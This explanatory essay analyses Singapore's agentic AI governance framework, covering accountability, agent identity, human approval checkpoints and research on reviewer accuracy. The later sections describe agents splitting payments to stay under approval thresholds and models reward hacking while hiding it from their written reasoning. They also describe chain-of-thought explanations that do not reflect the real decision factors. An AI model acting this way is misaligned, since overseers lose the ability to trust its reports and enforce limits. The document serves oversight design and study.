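- The *Technology Risk Management Team* helps to assess risks and advises on controls, such as who and what may access which data.
- The *AI Factory* designs, builds and maintains the application. It also watches for changes to the underlying models and manages updates, so that end users do not have to.
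- *End users and subject specialists* check each draft for accuracy, completeness and consistency with PwC's methods before anyone relies on it.

The use case owner is the most useful addition to IMDA's four groups. Suppose a finished report contains an invented market figure. The specialist who reviewed the draft was responsible for checking it, and the AI Factory was responsible for the safeguards meant to make such errors rare. The owner has to explain whether the whole arrangement was adequate, including whether specialists had enough time to check figures against their sources. Without an owner, the specialist and the AI Factory could each blame the other.

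PwC's application is an easy case, however, because its agents only write drafts and a person reviews everything they produce. At the retailer, the agent settles 900 of the day's 1,000 refund requests without a person reviewing them first, so far more depends on the people who designed and tested it. The PwC case study also includes no error figures, so it doesn't show how well PwC's division of duties works.

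### Tracing an action to a person

Dividing duties in advance does little good if the company cannot later tell which agent acted, and for whom. IMDA therefore recommends giving every agent its own identity, which other software can verify cryptographically. It also advises linking each identity to a supervisor or department, which is firmer than its advice in January, when it wrote only that an identity "may need to be tied" to one. Version 1.5 also recommends a central system that issues and tracks all identities, so that a company can find agents it no longer needs and withdraw their access.

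The records should show whether an agent is acting independently or on someone's behalf. An agent that pays refunds under the retailer's general policy is acting independently, but one that a supervisor has asked to clear a backlog is acting on that supervisor's behalf. IMDA wants deployers to record such delegations clearly. It also advises that an agent's permissions should generally expire after a set time or session and should not be transferable.

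At Terminal 3, a data privacy company based in Hong Kong, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly run of the payroll agent. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. A tamper-proof log records each step. If the company later finds a wrong payment, it can see what the director authorised and whether the agent stayed within those limits.

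IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A supervisor who may approve refunds of up to S$500 could not set up an agent that approves S$2,000. This stops employees from using an agent to get around their own limits, but it doesn't account for how quickly agents work. An agent with a clerk's permission to pay refunds of up to S$200 can settle 900 in a day, many more than the clerk can, and could pay out up to S$180,000. The retailer therefore also needs a limit on the daily total, similar to the ceiling in Terminal 3's credential.

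The rule is also difficult to apply when people with different permissions share an agent, because the agent may show one user data that only others are allowed to see. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test an internal agent for this problem. Knovel used seven accounts and four kinds of business data. It logged in as a user with restricted access, asked increasingly indirect questions about data outside that user's permissions, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

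Agents that create other agents pose an even harder problem, and IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle them poorly. If the refund agent starts a sub-agent to question the courier, the sub-agent needs some authority, but agents are not supposed to transfer their permissions. The retailer could resolve this by issuing the sub-agent its own narrower permission and recording which agent requested it.

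GovTech's internal registry would apply the idea across Singapore's public service. According to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026), it will track what agents do and who owns them. The registry is part of AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools meant to give every public officer a secure digital assistant. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said the security layers would stay the same when the government adds or replaces outside AI tools. These layers could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government. In June, some officers were testing the tools before a wider launch planned for later in the year.

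A registry of this kind shows which officer should be the first to explain a problem, but not whether that officer caused it. The cause may lie in a supplier's model or another department's data.

### A wrong payout after a model update

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's agent software switches to a new version of the model overnight. The next morning a customer, Mei, requests a S$150 refund on a faulty kettle but mistypes her order number, entering that of another customer, Arun. The old version would have detected that the names differed and prompted her to check. The new one refunds S$150 to Arun. No supervisor sees the payment because it is below S$200.

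The retailer owes Mei an explanation and the refund. It should not send her to the vendor or the model's developer, since she has no dealings with either. Her typing error may have triggered the mistake, but a refund process should be able to handle ordinary customer errors.

The retailer's product team should stop the agent from paying refunds, or return to the old model if the vendor allows it, and then look for similar payments since the update. IMDA recommends that model updates trigger a review, and says that such a material change may require a full review. The vendor should find out why its own tests missed the problem. Only the developer can change the model itself, but in the meantime the retailer can have the payment software block any refund whose recipient does not match the customer making the claim.

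The retailer can separately ask Arun to return the money. The law of unjust enrichment generally requires people to repay money they received by mistake, with some exceptions for those who spent it in good faith. Arun might reply that nobody at the retailer was mistaken, since nobody there knew of the payment. A court would then have to decide whose state of mind counts, as the judges did in *Quoine*. The retailer's claim against its suppliers depends on their contracts and the evidence in the records.

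| What the records show | Who answers to Mei | Who probably bears the loss if Arun does not repay |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changed the model without the notice it had promised | The retailer | The vendor, up to any limit in the contract |
| The vendor gave notice, and the retailer skipped its tests | The retailer | The retailer |
| The contract excludes liability for the model's errors | The retailer | The retailer, unless a court sets the exclusion aside |
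| The agent named the right account, but the payment tool sent the money elsewhere | The retailer | The payment company, subject to its terms |

If the vendor pays, it may have a claim against the model's developer under a contract that the retailer has never seen. A lawsuit would not be worthwhile over S$150, but it could be if an update misdirected hundreds of refunds. In either case, a log of the account number that the agent passed to the payment tool is essential, because without it the vendor and the payment company can keep blaming each other.

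### Small deployers and large suppliers

All this depends on the deployer getting a decent contract. A small company cannot negotiate with a global software company and will usually have to accept standard terms that promise little and can change at any time. IMDA's advice to "require transparency and accountability" from suppliers is of little use to a buyer whose business the suppliers can easily do without. There may soon be many such buyers. *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (Haylock, 2026) reports that the government will encourage smaller firms to adopt AI with 400% tax deductions on qualifying AI spending in 2027 and 2028, capped at S$50,000 a year.

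A defender of the framework can reply that a deployer without bargaining power can still limit what an agent does, and has good reason to if it cannot find out how the agent works. The shop cannot rewrite the vendor's terms, but it can refuse to connect the agent to its payment system, set a low limit on refunds, or try the agent on a few products first.

The other options are less realistic. *Securing Agentic AI* notes that few companies have the resources to train their own models and build agents from scratch. It also cites an MIT finding that AI purchases from vendors succeed about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for in-house projects. A small shop that follows IMDA's suggestion to consider building its own agent could end up with a worse one. Switching vendors does not help if the new vendor's terms are much the same.

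The law offers limited help. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act can invalidate unreasonable exclusions of liability in a supplier's standard terms, but it may not cover a contract governed by foreign law. The shop may therefore have to absorb losses that it could have prevented only by giving up the agent's most useful functions. Even so, the objection does not show that small deployers should escape accountability to their customers, who have even less influence over the supplier.

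One remedy is to place more duties on developers. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, contrasts two models. In the developer-centred model, the companies that build the most capable AI have special authority, for example to withhold a model that fails safety tests, because they know its dangers best. In the deployer-centred model, the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences has the final say over it. Wang rates both Singapore's framework and the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework "strongly downstream", meaning that they favour the deployer-centred model. The EU is mixed but leans towards providers, since its AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and share information with the businesses that use them. EU deployers still have their own duties, such as monitoring systems and keeping logs.

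Wang prefers the deployer-centred model for decisions about particular actions. A model's developer does not know the retailer's returns policy, contracts or customers, so giving the developer the final say would create "authority without consequence". Wang accepts that developers should keep strong authority over whether a dangerous model is released. The paper also promotes Wang's own control scheme, in which each agent action carries a portable record of its approval and outcome, so Wang has an interest in favouring deployers.

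The argument is convincing for decisions such as whether Mei should get her refund, but weaker for defects that many deployers share. If 500 shops use the same refund software, a faulty model update affects them all, and it makes more sense for the vendor to test for the fault once than for each shop to discover it separately. Deployers also don't bear all the consequences of an agent's mistakes. Mei went without her money first, and the retailer bears that cost only if it is made to pay her back.

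The framework currently leaves duties to test updates, announce them and disclose known faults largely to contracts. Imposing these duties directly would help small deployers most, because they cannot negotiate such terms themselves. Singapore could do this and still hold the deployer accountable to the customer.

### The moral crumple zone

Within the company, the person supervising the AI agent may have the least power. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. She called this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile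 Island nuclear plant in the United States, the operators received much of the blame, although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

The retailer's supervisor could easily end up in the same position. Suppose management allows one hour a day to review the 100 large refunds, or 36 seconds each, and the supervisor sees only the agent's summary of each claim. After a model update, the agent starts reporting that couriers have confirmed returns when they have not. The supervisor approves a S$900 refund for a television that was never returned, because the summary looks the same as a correct one and there is no time to call the courier.

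IMDA's principle could make this worse, because it holds "the humans who oversee" agents accountable alongside the organisation. *Securing Agentic AI* expects end users to review approval requests carefully and watch for "deceptive behavior", which is difficult for someone who has 36 seconds and a summary written by the agent. Good records can add to the unfairness, because the log contains the supervisor's name and the time of the approval, but probably not the manager's decision that an hour a day was enough.

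Under the framework, decision makers and product teams have duties too. Accountability in IMDA's sense is a duty to explain and repair, which need not involve blaming anyone. The supervisor can explain what was on the screen, and the people who designed it can explain why it left out the courier's record. PwC's arrangement makes this clearer by holding the use case owner accountable for whether human oversight was appropriate in the first place.

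IMDA does not say when a reviewer should be free of blame, so deployers need their own test. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same information, time and training would have rejected the refund. The supervisor must also have had the authority to reject it without being penalised for slowing the work down. If a careful person would have approved it too, the failure belongs to whoever designed the checkpoint or set the workload. To apply the test, the retailer must record who set the approval threshold, who decided how long reviews should take, who accepted the model update and who clicked "approve".

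The test does not excuse a supervisor who had three hours and direct access to the courier's records but approved all 100 refunds in five minutes, because that supervisor neglected a duty they could have performed. Management would still have to explain how many days this went on before anyone noticed.

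## Which actions need human approval

The retailer's supervisor had only 36 seconds for each large refund because management sent 100 of them a day to someone with an hour to spare. The retailer could allow more time or send fewer refunds for approval. To send fewer, it has to decide which actions can safely go ahead without human approval.

A *checkpoint* makes the agent wait until a human approves. With only an alert or a pause button, the agent continues unless someone intervenes, so a payment still goes out if the supervisor does nothing. A checkpoint can come at a fixed stage of a workflow, such as the end of shortlisting in a hiring process, or before every action of a certain kind, such as a payment.

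### Four triggers for approval

IMDA advises deployers to require approval especially before sensitive actions, and suggests four triggers:

- *High-stakes actions and decisions*, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may trigger liability.
- *Irreversible actions*, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
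- *Outlier or atypical behaviour*, such as accessing a database outside the agent's work scope or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median distance.
- *User-defined limits*, such as a customer's instruction that an agent must ask before any purchase above a certain amount.

Read literally, the list would require approval for nearly everything the refund agent does. Each refund is a payment and each reply to a customer is a communication, so the supervisor would have to approve all 1,000 refunds and the emails that go with them. But IMDA only says that checkpoints "can include" these actions, and elsewhere it accepts agents that make payments below a set amount on their own. The advice is consistent only if deployers weigh how hard an action is to undo against how much harm it could do. A wrong S$15 refund, for example, does little harm even if the money can't be recovered.

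Deployers can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions before launch. An engineer reviews what each of the agent's tools can do and marks which actions need approval. For example, looking up an order might need no approval, while refunds above S$200 and all account deletions would. Simple software can then apply the list without analysing the agent's reasoning. It can also enforce a spending limit once the user has set one.

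An outlier such as a 17-kilometre delivery route is not wrong in itself, so a monitor can detect it only by comparing it with normal routes. The monitor could collect the distances of past trips between the same two districts, find that the median is 8 kilometres, and require human approval for any route of 16 kilometres or more. The median works well for this because a few very long trips hardly change it.

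Such a monitor has predictable weaknesses. It has no past routes to compare against in a district the company has never served. If a flood closes a bridge, every route becomes long and the agent asks for approval of all of them. If the agent's routes get slightly longer each month, the median rises with them, and a route that would once have needed approval no longer does. The company could avoid this by always using the median from a period when it knew the routes were good.

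IMDA's other example of an outlier is an agent accessing a database outside its work scope. The deployer can detect this with a list of permitted databases, without statistics, and blocking the access is usually better than asking a busy person about it. IMDA suggests denying new actions by default when no approval policy covers them.

Users may also set their own limits, in addition to the organisation's. One customer may let a shopping agent spend up to S$500 without asking, and another only S$50. In November, CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026) reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) was developing a common protocol that banks could use to check what a customer's agent may do and what it may access. A bank could then stop a payment the customer never authorised, even if the agent had ignored its instructions.

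IMDA's list does not include the agent's uncertainty. Microsoft has argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose report on agent risks followed a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May. An uncertainty trigger would help with a blurred receipt or an ambiguous complaint but not with an agent that is confidently wrong, so it could only supplement the four triggers on IMDA's list.

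### Why IMDA does not ask for approval of everything

IMDA's reason is scale. Bengio and colleagues go further, writing that approving each action becomes "impossible" as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions.

In the refund example, the review work grows quickly. Suppose a proper review takes two minutes, enough to read the customer's message and check the order.

| What needs approval | Reviews a day | Time at two minutes each |
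|---|---|---|
| Refunds above S$200 | 100 | 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes) |
| All refunds | 1,000 | 2,000 minutes (33 hours 20 minutes) |
| Each of four steps in every refund | 4,000 | 8,000 minutes (over 133 hours) |

One supervisor can review the large refunds in half a working day. Reviewing every refund would take more than four people working eight hours without a break, and the retailer might as well have those people handle the claims themselves. A supervisor with only an hour a day can properly review 30 refunds.

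The same arithmetic can help set the threshold. Suppose the supervisor's time costs S$30 an hour, so a two-minute review costs S$1. The agent wrongly pays 1% of refunds, and a careful reviewer catches 80% of those. Reviewing a refund then saves, on average, 0.8% of its value, which covers the cost of the review only if the refund is at least S$125. The break-even point would rise to S$250 if the agent's error rate were 0.5%, or if the error rate stayed at 1% but rushed reviewers caught only 40% of the errors.

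This calculation counts only the retailer's money. It leaves out the customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, and that mistake will never trigger a payment threshold because no payment takes place. A hospital also cannot set a break-even price for a wrong diagnosis. For such decisions, the deployer has to judge what harm it is willing to risk, and it may decide that a person should make all of them.

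### How four companies drew the line

Four case studies in IMDA's framework describe where companies put their checkpoints.

| Company | What the agent does alone | Where a human approves or decides | What the agent may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dayos (IT support) | Password resets, access requests and status inquiries: 60% of tickets | Repairs to connections between systems and changes to the list of accounts in the company's books: 30% | Software releases, security changes and permission changes: 10% |
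| Tencent CodeBuddy (coding) | Read files and list directories | Edits, shell commands and network requests | Use outside tools that the rules deny |
| X0PA (recruitment) | Score and rank candidates | Shortlisting and final selection | Make the final hiring decision |
| OCBC (private banking) | Extract figures, draft memos and check them | Review after document analysis; final approval | Make credit, onboarding or risk decisions |

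Dayos scored every type of IT ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It requires human approval only in the middle tier, where the agent diagnoses a fault and proposes a repair, and a qualified engineer must approve the repair before anything happens. Dayos bans the agent from taking the riskiest actions, even with an engineer's approval. Reviewers can miss errors, so a ban is safer where a single missed error could be disastrous. Dayos says it may reconsider some of these bans as safeguards improve.

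The lowest tier is more debatable. Dayos calls every action in it reversible, but that depends on what other people can do before someone reverses the action. The person who filed the ticket confirms the agent's proposal, and that person knows whether a new password works. However, an impostor posing as an employee would confirm it too, and changing the password back would not recover any files copied in the meantime. An audit every two weeks would come far too late to prevent this.

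Tencent sets CodeBuddy's default approval rules by type of action. Reading needs no approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, is permanent for that project or command. Network requests need approval. For outside tools, rules determine whether a tool is allowed, denied or requires the agent to ask, and there is an extra check the first time an engineer connects a new tool server.

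It seems odd that permission lasts longer for shell commands than for edits, since a shell command can delete a whole directory. Tencent partly makes up for this with a monitor that can make CodeBuddy ask again. This can happen if an engineer has permanently approved a command that fetches documentation, and the agent later proposes a similar one that also writes an unexpected file. Users and organisations can also change the defaults, loosening them for a prototype with no live passwords and tightening them for a project connected to production systems. This goes beyond IMDA's fourth trigger, which describes users adding to the organisation's limits.

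At X0PA, recruiters and hiring managers decide who is shortlisted and who is finally selected, and they can override the agent's recommendations. The shortlist is a sensible place for a checkpoint because most applicants drop out there, but its value depends on which profiles recruiters read. X0PA warns that its agents can misinterpret unusual career paths. If a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 profiles, an excellent candidate whom the agent ranked 300th is rejected without any human considering the application.

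OCBC uses agents at Bank of Singapore, its private banking subsidiary, to read tax filings, company reports and property documents and then draft a memo on how a client became wealthy. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them. People review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents and again at the end. Without the earlier review, a misread income figure would run through the whole memo, and someone reading only the finished text might not notice it.

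All four are the companies' own accounts, and none includes data on how many wrong actions the human reviewers caught. They show that companies can divide work in these ways, but not that the divisions are in the right place.

At a fifth company, Stability Solutions, employees vet messages from outsiders before the company's public-facing agent reads them, to filter out hidden instructions and attempts to extract trade secrets. This protects against attacks that a reviewer of the agent's replies might miss, but not against the agent misunderstanding an innocent question. Stability expects to drop the vetting as the agent becomes more reliable.

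### Hard cases

A list of risky actions works well when a single action causes the damage, but damage often comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the retailer has an agent tidy its customer records. The agent marks 5,000 accounts as inactive, moves them to an archive and shortens the archive's retention period from a year to a week. Staff could undo any of these steps in minutes. A week later, the storage software automatically and permanently deletes the archived records, although the agent never gave a command to delete anything.

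A checkpoint on the delete command would have missed this. The retailer could treat a change to the retention period as a deletion, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand. It could also have a person review the agent's plan before work starts, since the end result is easier to see in the plan than in any single step. Or it could require the agent to ask for approval after changing, say, 500 records in a day. That limit is crude, but it works even when nobody has foreseen how the damage might happen.

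Splitting a payment can avoid a threshold in a similar way. If the refund agent needs approval above S$200, it can pay back S$600 in three instalments of S$200 without asking anyone. It may do this without trying to evade the rule, for example because the customer returned three items separately or because it found that smaller payments go through faster. A dishonest customer who has guessed the threshold could also file a series of S$190 claims.

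The retailer should therefore apply the threshold to the total for each order and each customer's total over a month. The S$600 refund would then need approval however the agent divided it. Fraudsters could still spread their claims over a dozen accounts, so the retailer also needs the outlier trigger to monitor for patterns such as many new accounts sharing one delivery address.

Emails are harder because their effect depends on what they say. An agent can use the same tool to tell customers their parcels are on the way and to accept a supplier's offer. Suppose a supplier offers the retailer 500 kettles at S$40 each, and an agent that handles correspondence replies, "Yes, please go ahead." An email can generally accept an offer, so the retailer may now owe S$20,000. Under IMDA's risk factors, an action may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

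Approving every email would bring back the workload problem. The retailer could let the agent send fixed templates without approval and hold any freely written email to a supplier for approval. To distinguish among the freely written emails, the retailer would need software that checks whether each draft makes a promise. IMDA accepts such model-based safeguards where fixed rules cannot easily define a risk, though they can also be wrong. So a deployer cannot always list even high-stakes actions in advance. The retailer may be safer giving the agent no authority to buy and telling suppliers that only a signed purchase order commits the company.

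IMDA's triggers call for human approval, and IMDA recommends using agents to monitor other agents only as a complement. A second agent can check 1,000 refunds in minutes, but it may share the first one's faults. If each agent misses 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both. But if both run on the same model and misread the returns policy in the same way, the second will approve nearly all the refunds that the first got wrong.

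A reasonable compromise is to let the second agent reject a payment or send it to the supervisor, but its approval should never replace the supervisor's where the rules require one. Its mistakes may then cause delay or extra work, but they can't remove a safeguard. Companies should apply the same rule to agents that delegate tasks to sub-agents. Bengio and colleagues recommend that whoever runs the software coordinating the agents should oversee the whole chain.

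Finally, waiting for approval can do harm. Suppose a security agent notices at 3 a.m. that an intruder is copying the retailer's customer database. Disconnecting the server would stop the theft but also close the online shop, so it is a high-stakes action, and the manager who could approve it is asleep. IMDA suggests denying actions by default when supervisors are unreachable. That is good advice for a refund, since the customer can wait until morning, but in this case it would let the intruder finish copying the database.

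The retailer should decide in advance which protective actions the agent may take alone. It could reasonably let the agent disconnect a server, because staff can reconnect it and an unnecessary closure would lose a few hours of sales. Wiping the server should still need approval. IMDA suggests halting an agent after a serious alert until somebody can assess the problem, but a payroll agent that stops halfway leaves half the staff unpaid. For each checkpoint, the deployer should choose a default based on what would happen if nobody answered for an hour.

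### Fewer checkpoints or more?

One reason to require fewer approvals is that approvers become less attentive as requests pile up. Another is that there are better alternatives, such as sandboxes, which don't depend on anyone staying alert. GovTech found during its rollout of coding agents that letting users run the agents in sandboxes could reduce the burden on human approvers. A sandboxed agent can carry out some commands without approval because its mistakes cannot spread outside the sandbox.

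Finance is also moving towards automated checks. In July, MAS and industry participants published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that SAFR responds to agents acting at speeds "beyond practical human oversight". Under SAFR, software verifies and records each proposed action before the agent carries it out, to keep the action within a predefined mandate and risk limits. Companies have tested the approach in areas such as payments and wealth management.

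According to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*, SAFR also covers when to activate human oversight. SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. An automated check only enforces a mandate, so it can approve a foolish trade that is within the client's limits.

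Research by Anthropic, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, suggests that as users gain experience, they more often let agents proceed without approving each action, but also interrupt them more often. This fits the idea that watching an agent and stepping in can replace some approvals. It does not prove that experienced users catch more errors, and people can step in only when the agent works slowly enough for them to follow.

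Those who want more checkpoints can argue that little is yet known about a newly deployed agent. Josephine Teo made a similar point in a panel discussion on 21 January, the day before the framework's launch. She said that some transactions may be unsuitable for trying out agents, and that companies should start with low-risk uses and build confidence over time, according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents*.

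Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, has asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager. *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026) reports this remark and the view of Alvin Tan, a Minister of State, that guardrails in finance must be proportionate to risk. Menon's comparison is good, but it supports firm limits more than constant approvals. A portfolio manager typically works within a mandate that restricts what to buy and how much to risk, without asking the client to approve each trade.

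Singapore's advice to private users is stricter than Tencent's defaults for engineers. IMDA and the cyber and digital agencies told users in their November advisory on personal agents to require approval for significant actions and to choose one-time approval rather than options such as "always allow", according to AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026). In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approvals for shell commands last indefinitely. The difference is partly justified, since an engineer working on a prototype can usually restore earlier code, while a user cannot take back an embarrassing email that an agent has sent. The difference is harder to justify on a project that handles live customer data.

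The stronger case is for starting with more checkpoints and removing some later, as long as the agent's record supports it. Bengio and colleagues call this "graduated autonomy" and want agents to be given more autonomy only as they demonstrate reliability. For the first month, the retailer might require human approval for every refund above S$50. If careful reviews find almost no errors between S$50 and S$200, it can raise the threshold to S$200 and use the time saved to review larger or more unusual claims. That record covers only the version of the agent used in the trial, so when the vendor switches to a new model, the retailer should go back to S$50 until the new version has proved reliable enough for the higher limit.

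## How approval is requested and enforced

A well-placed checkpoint still fails if the approver cannot tell what the agent is about to do, or if the agent can go ahead without an answer. The retailer's supervisor approved a S$900 refund for a television that was never returned, because the only evidence on screen was the agent's own summary. IMDA therefore advises on the form of approval requests as well as their timing.

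### What an approver needs to know

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests instead of long logs or raw data. A request should give the context, make the risk clear and include useful information such as a confidence score. The approver also needs the expertise to judge the action. For example, people who "vibe code", or have an agent write software from plain-language instructions, may be unable to tell whether the code is good.

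A good request to approve the television refund would give the amount, the card it would go to, the customer's reason and the courier's record, so that the supervisor could compare that record with the agent's claim. A confidence score would help only if the retailer had tested it. Of the refunds that the agent rates 95% certain, about 95% should turn out to be correct. If only 80% are, the supervisor will have too much confidence in the agent's ratings.

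In an example from IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy proposes a one-line command that copies a database, compresses the copy and saves it. It explains in plain language that the command will make a full backup and put it in the backup folder under today's date. It also says that the engineer will have to enter the database's administrator password, and that the original database "will not be modified".

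Most engineers could approve this command in seconds, but an experienced one might notice side effects that the explanation omits. The file name contains only the date, so a second backup on the same day would overwrite the first. If the second attempt failed, a broken backup would replace a good one. By default, the copying program also stops other software from changing the data while it runs, so a live shop might be unable to record orders. The explanation makes the command easier to understand, but the approver still needs to know something about databases.

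Even a short command can mislead if the approval prompt doesn't explain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

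### Approve, edit or justify

IMDA suggests three forms of human input. The table matches them to actions at the retailer.

| Form of input | Best suited to | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | A single action with a clear effect | Let the agent open a supplier database | The approver cannot correct an action that is nearly right |
| Edit the plan | A long task whose steps are visible in advance | Strike out "shorten the retention period" from a plan to tidy customer records | The agent may meet something the plan did not foresee |
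| Justify in writing | A rare action with serious consequences | Wipe a server after a break-in | It is slow, and people may paste in the same reason each time |

IMDA wants supervisors to justify their decision in writing before they approve or reject a request. This is sensible, because if only rejections needed a reason, a busy supervisor could save time by approving.

Users may also want to propose an alternative to the agent's suggestion, an option that IMDA does not list. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that operates a web browser. When the agent asked for approval, some wanted to propose an alternative rather than accept or reject its suggestion. With this option, the retailer's supervisor could hold the television refund until the courier replies.

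Much oversight also happens before any approval request. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance and plan with the agent, in addition to monitoring it and reviewing its work afterwards. The interviews cannot show how many errors each habit prevents.

### Do better requests help people catch errors?

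The most direct evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which studies errors that cannot be seen in the action itself. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so an approver who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

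Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four kinds of approval request, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
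| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference from the plain log was small enough to be chance. This organisation made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions in those cases. The two fuller displays were considerably more tiring than the short description.

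These results complicate IMDA's advice to keep requests short. The shortest request was the quickest to answer but the worst at exposing unsafe actions. A deployer should cut raw data that the approver will not read, but keep the user's original limits and the history relevant to them.

At the review speed measured with the best display, the retailer's supervisor could review 100 large refunds in about 55 minutes, just within the hour that management allows. But half the actions in the study were unsafe, whereas the retailer's agent wrongly pays about 1% of refunds. If the study's rates carried over, the supervisor would have about a three-in-four chance of catching the one wrong refund and would hold up 14 valid ones. In practice, a supervisor who almost never sees a bad refund would probably approve more refunds, both valid and wrong.

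Other studies found that a better display can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to use the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

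The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work on another 12 participants. A flowchart of the agent's steps was the least effective, with participants recognising only 39% of wrong answers. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

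In a third study, 12 new participants used a display built around the checklist. They took about 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% versus 73%. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but a row of green ticks may have reassured people about requirements that the agent had only reported meeting.

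*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people who supervised a programming agent. They were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. More evidence would not have helped those who misread it, which supports IMDA's emphasis on expertise.

Supervision can still be useful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs, such as hidden terms, in 14 of 16 tasks. But they reported noticing fewer of those designs than people who worked alone, and several said watching the agent had narrowed their attention.

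Editing plans has less support. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) could edit an agent's plans for everyday tasks, such as arranging a trip or exchanging currency, before the agent carried them out. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026, so the result may not hold for agents that write better plans. Editing also lets users state preferences that the agent could not have guessed.

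### Why an agent's reasoning is weak evidence

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. IMDA warns that a chain of thought is not comparable to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did, so it may be unreliable as an explanation for the approver.

IMDA cites a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit faults in their training tasks to earn rewards. They did so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned this in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

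The figures depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also planted cues in questions and found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cues' influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models give more faithful accounts, but not entirely faithful ones.

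*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews evidence that the faithfulness of a model's reasoning varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a deployer cannot measure it once and rely on the result everywhere. A model may also appear faithful while leaving out important factors.

The retailer's agent may therefore write that it recommends a refund because the courier confirmed the return, when the customer's angry tone had more influence. The supervisor could not detect this by reading the explanation more carefully. The product team could test for it before launch by using a method that *Position* (2026) describes, in which they change the factor the model called decisive and check whether its decision changes. If the agent still recommends the refund after the team removes the courier's confirmation, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

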